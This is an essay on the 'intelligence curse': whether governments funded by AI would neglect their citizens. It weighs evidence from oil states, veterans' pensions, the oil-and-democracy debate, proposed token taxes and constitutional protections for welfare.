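*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes what might happen if states lost the financial incentive to provide for their people. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that taxes engineers collects more when its schools train more of them. If nearly all its revenue came from AI companies, a new school would raise its costs but not its income.

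David Duvenaud, in his interview with Wiblin, says that people without jobs could become a threat to the state. He thinks governments would restrict protest to avoid collapse if 30% or 40% of people had all day to protest. He also thinks people living on a fixed pot of public money would have a reason to argue that others deserved less of it. But he accepts that people might persuade the government to enlarge the pot, and that keeping them alive could be very cheap, so he doesn't treat the bad outcome as certain.

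Being needed hasn't always protected people. Slave plantations depended on slaves, and landlords in early modern Eastern Europe responded to a shortage of peasants by tying them to the land. Workers gain from being needed when they can leave, strike or rebel.

The history of the vote is mixed too. Britain gave some women the vote in 1918, and politicians pointed to their work during the war. But the law left out women under 30, including many who had worked in the munitions factories. France also relied on women's work in that war but didn't give them the vote until 1944. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, during peacetime. Drago and Laine accept that new ideas about individual rights and the wealth to afford public services also mattered.

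### Pensions for old soldiers

Military service gives a more specific test. *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, examines the pensions that the United States paid to Union veterans of the Civil War. Congress created the scheme in 1862, when the Union badly needed recruits, for soldiers disabled by the war and the families of the dead. Conscription, which followed in 1863, directly supplied only a small part of the army but pushed many other men to volunteer.

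The pensions the United States paid to Union veterans of the Civil War partly fit the argument that governments provide for people they need, but the scheme expanded most when the army no longer needed these men. In 1890 Congress extended pensions to veterans who couldn't do manual work, even if the war hadn't caused their disability. By 1910, about 28% of American men aged 65 or over were receiving one. Skocpol attributes much of this growth to competition between political parties, which wanted veterans' votes in closely fought northern states.

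So the need for soldiers helped to start the pensions, and votes helped to expand them. But former Confederate soldiers got no federal pension, and neither did most poor old people who had never fought. The United States didn't create a national pension scheme for ordinary workers until 1935.

### Three countries with oil

Governments funded mainly by oil need their people's taxes less than other governments do. If the argument is right, we should expect them to provide less for their people. The income and life expectancy figures below are rounded from World Bank and United Nations estimates.

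| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income (GDP) per person, 2023 | $88,000 | $21,000 | $7,000 |
| Life expectancy, 2023 | 83 years | 80 years | 64 years |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 2010 | 3 | 9 | 109 |

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s, when both were very poor. Yet Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109.

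Equatorial Guinea had less time than Oman, because its large-scale oil production began in the mid-1990s, whereas Oman began exporting oil in 1967. That can't be the whole explanation, since Equatorial Guinea's death rate in 2010 was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, although it was far richer than most of the region.

Eibl and Hertog think the difference was fear of revolution. In the 1960s and 1970s, Marxist rebels in the Omani region of Dhofar tried to overthrow the monarchy. The sultan fought them, but he also expanded public services to win over people who might have joined them. Oil revenue let him pay for both soldiers and clinics, whereas a poor government often has to choose.

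To see whether this held elsewhere, they compared oil-rich countries that faced an organised movement to take over the central government with those that didn't. Over the 15 years after such a threat began, the threatened countries reduced inequality in healthcare and education. Their secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher, though the results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, perhaps because better public services don't satisfy people who want their own state.

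These results support part of the argument about need. Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers who face no threat to keep most of the money for themselves. But rulers can also provide for people whose work they don't need, because they fear them.

The Gulf monarchies give another reason to think that governments do not provide only for people whose work they need. In Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners greatly outnumber citizens and do most of the work in private companies. Citizens are much less necessary to production, yet they get the generous public services and secure government jobs, while a foreign builder may lose the right to stay when his job ends.

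Norway is a weaker test than it seems, because oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue and the government still needs taxpayers. Norway has saved its oil money in a fund that Drago and Laine valued in 2025 at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets a similar share of its revenue, about a third, from mining, but most of its people are extremely poor. How the two governments use the money evidently matters more than the share of revenue it provides. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, an advantage that few other countries have had.

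### A claim that doesn't hold up

In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) also use oil states as a warning about AI. They say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

The claim is wrong about Oman, which had one of the fastest falls in child deaths in the world. It is very hard to believe of Saudi Arabia. Good poverty statistics are scarce there, and some citizens are certainly poor, but income averages more than $30,000 per person and life expectancy is about 79. The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela, where surveys have found most households in poverty since the economy collapsed. Even there, the collapse of oil revenue explains much of the hardship, because the government could no longer afford what it used to provide.

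Many statistical studies find that oil-rich countries have worse health and education, but Eibl and Hertog point out a common flaw. These studies compare an oil country with others that have the same income. A country that reached that income by manufacturing probably had to educate its workers first, so the oil country looks worse by comparison. A fairer comparison would be with the same country without oil, which would probably be much poorer. A few studies try to allow for this and find that resources improve health and education on average.

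### Does oil weaken democracy?

People can have good clinics without any say in how the country is run. Oil revenue might help rulers avoid elections even where it pays for better healthcare, because it lets them keep taxes low and reward their supporters.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons could mistake long-standing differences between countries for an effect of oil. For example, a country that had been a dictatorship for 50 years before anyone drilled a well would count as an oil-rich dictatorship, even though oil could not have made it one.

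Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using records going back as far as 1800, and asked whether it became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no such general tendency. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they thought at most eight might have suffered politically.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, ran the same data through the same models but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Most of the two centuries of data contain very little evidence about oil's effect, because no country produced even $100 worth per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Then governments took over the oil industry in one country after another, and the money went to the rulers.

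Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the other dictatorships became democracies five times as often as the producers.

They also criticised the count of 53 oil countries. Most of these became more democratic, but countries without oil improved much more. Looking only at the oil countries is like judging a medicine by whether patients recovered, without comparing them to people who didn't take it.

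Andersen and Ross make the stronger case in this exchange, though their result covers only about three decades. Many of the oil-poor countries that became democratic in those years were in Eastern Europe, where the Soviet Union's collapse mattered far more than the lack of oil. Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), concludes that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

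Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, as long as their institutions withstand AI as well as Norway's withstood oil.

### People who already don't work

Governments spend large sums on people who aren't working and mostly won't work again. In the 2024 fiscal year, the United States spent about $2.3 trillion on Social Security and Medicare, roughly a third of all federal spending. Most of this went to people over 65, and much of the rest to people with disabilities. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, public pensions alone cost about 8% of national income.

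Governments might still provide for people they do not need because those people vote. Voting explains much of the support such people have received, including Civil War veterans, and it would still matter if nobody had a job. But it may not guarantee that support. Duvenaud expects competition between countries to leave elected governments with little choice, and says nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Switzerland did vote on a ban in 1962, but few other countries have let voters decide such things. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to write and interpret the laws.

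Another reply is that pensioners have already worked and are collecting what they were promised. Past work makes a large difference to American disability benefits, but people who have never worked can still get something. In 2026, disabled people who had worked and paid into Social Security long enough received about $1,600 a month on average. Those without enough work history could get at most $994 a month from the main federal programme for poor people with disabilities.

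Governments may also support people who don't work for the sake of relatives who do. A nurse whose disabled brother gets good care can go to work without worrying about him, and she would be furious if the government took that care away. This explanation is hard to test because nearly everyone has some family. It also leaves open what would happen if her whole family were out of work.

None of these replies explains everything, because voters also support help for strangers. Saez thinks economists underestimate this support because they model people as self-interested individuals, even though people have looked after the young, the sick and the old since they were hunter-gatherers. If he is right, much of this support could survive mass unemployment, provided people still controlled the government.

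Governments that nobody can vote out have sometimes treated people they considered useless with extreme cruelty. Nazi Germany murdered more than 200,000 people with disabilities and mental illnesses, after propaganda that presented them as a waste of public money. Relatives and clergy protested, and in August 1941 Hitler halted the gassings at special centres, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. The protests saved only some of the victims, even though the state still needed the relatives' cooperation in the war.

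### What oil states still need people for

An oil state may not need many taxpayers, but it does need soldiers to protect it. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this limits a government. It can't do too much harm to the families and communities its soldiers come from, because the soldiers could overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup soon collapsed.

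Some rulers already try to escape this limit by hiring foreign soldiers or police, who have fewer ties to the population. AI could take this much further, since autonomous weapons would have no such ties at all. Surveillance software might identify the organisers of a protest before it began. AI could also let government offices run with few officials, so fewer people could leak a document or delay an order they thought was wrong.

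This weakens the most hopeful lesson from Oman. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people in an AI-run autocracy, because the government could detect or defeat nearly any uprising. They also argue that a ruler who gives in to rebels can return to repression later. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic that concessions tend to last, because taking away people's clinics and pensions gives opponents something to organise around. But this deters a ruler only if the opponents could do some damage.

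Drago and Laine use an older example to argue that weapons shape societies. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron was cheaper, so rulers could arm many ordinary men. Drago and Laine say power and wealth then became more evenly spread. The pattern is plausible, but it isn't a rule. The Assyrian Empire had large armies with iron weapons and was notorious for deporting the peoples it conquered.

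Oil also differs from AI in ways that could make AI less dangerous. Oil brings in money but doesn't make a doctor's visit cheaper, whereas AI might make healthcare and food so cheap that even a selfish government could easily provide them. The government's opponents could also use AI, if they were allowed to have it. But oil runs out, which gives a sensible ruler some reason to educate people for whatever comes next, and a government that lived on AI wouldn't have that reason.

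### Taxing AI before it is too late

If people will have less bargaining power later, it makes sense to secure protections now. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax for this purpose. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and AI companies often bill customers for each one. A 10% tax on a customer's $100 bill would raise $10 for the government.

Each country would tax the AI used there, even if the model ran abroad. This would help poor countries that have many AI users but no AI companies. The company that runs the computers would check how many tokens the AI company had sold. If it couldn't verify the number from outside, it would apply a standard rate based on typical use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's workings.

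The proposal exempts AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. That is reasonable while people are still the main customers, which is the period the tax is designed for. The exemption would be a serious gap later if automated mines and factories traded mostly with one another, as in Critch's production web, because a growing part of the economy would not pay the tax.

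The tax would also have to raise a lot of money to replace today's taxes on work. If Americans spent $100 billion a year on taxable AI services, a 10% rate would raise $10 billion. Social Security and Medicare cost about 230 times as much.

Irwin and colleagues worry that governments will lose interest in people once their revenue comes from AI, but a successful token tax would itself give governments that kind of revenue, much as royalties do for an oil state. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about redistribution in general. It would help people who had lost their wages, but it would also leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. A token tax would therefore have to come with rules about who gets the money.

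The size of the payments may also matter. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) found that sharing out a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing out a small part can trigger it. Paying people directly worked better than giving the money to local governments. The study is about oil, but it suggests that a token payment isn't necessarily better than none.

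### Could later governments take it back?

A legal right to food or healthcare gives people something to rely on besides a politician's goodwill. South Africa's constitution includes rights to healthcare, food and social security, within the state's available resources. In 2002 its Constitutional Court ordered the government, which had resisted, to make available in public hospitals a drug that reduced the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies. Many of the women who benefited were poor and had little economic power.

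But people can have a legal right to food and still not receive it. India's National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles about two-thirds of the population to cheap grain, yet households in Jharkhand lost their rations when the state changed how it checked identities and calculated deliveries. To protect people from mistakes like these, a law would also need to give them a quick way to complain and some food while they wait.

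A later government could also repeal the law. Alaska's experience shows how much a promise's security depends on whether it is written into the constitution or into ordinary law. The state's constitution has protected the savings in its oil fund since 1976, but the yearly payment to residents rests on ordinary law. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half the money for the payments, cutting each one from roughly $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The veto did not touch the savings, but it halved a very popular payment in a democracy where every voter received it.

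Writing the payment into the constitution would make it harder to cut. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests constitutional protection for the budgets of institutions that deal with long-term problems, so that only a supermajority could change them. Spending on food and care could be protected in the same way. If a cut needed two-thirds of the legislature, a government with 55% of the seats couldn't make it alone. But Hungary's ruling party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and replaced the whole constitution the next year.

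Sahoo is pessimistic about weaker safeguards, such as ways for people to contest AI decisions. In his simulations, people lose the ability to recover control within 15 to 20 years without such safeguards and within 25 to 35 years with them. These figures depend on assumptions he chose, so they are not useful as a forecast. A delay could still be valuable if people used it to establish stronger protections.

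Drago and Laine would rather prevent people from losing bargaining power than compensate them afterward. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and they want ordinary people to control their own AI systems. Governments would then still have a reason to invest in people, but only as long as a person with AI produces more than AI alone.

Constitutional rights also need someone to enforce them. When a court orders a government to pay, officials have to send the money, and in the worst case police or soldiers have to choose between the court and the president. If AI systems did these jobs, a president who controlled them could ignore the court without persuading anyone. Legislators who wanted a right to food to last would also have to decide whose orders those systems obey, and make sure they refuse illegal ones.
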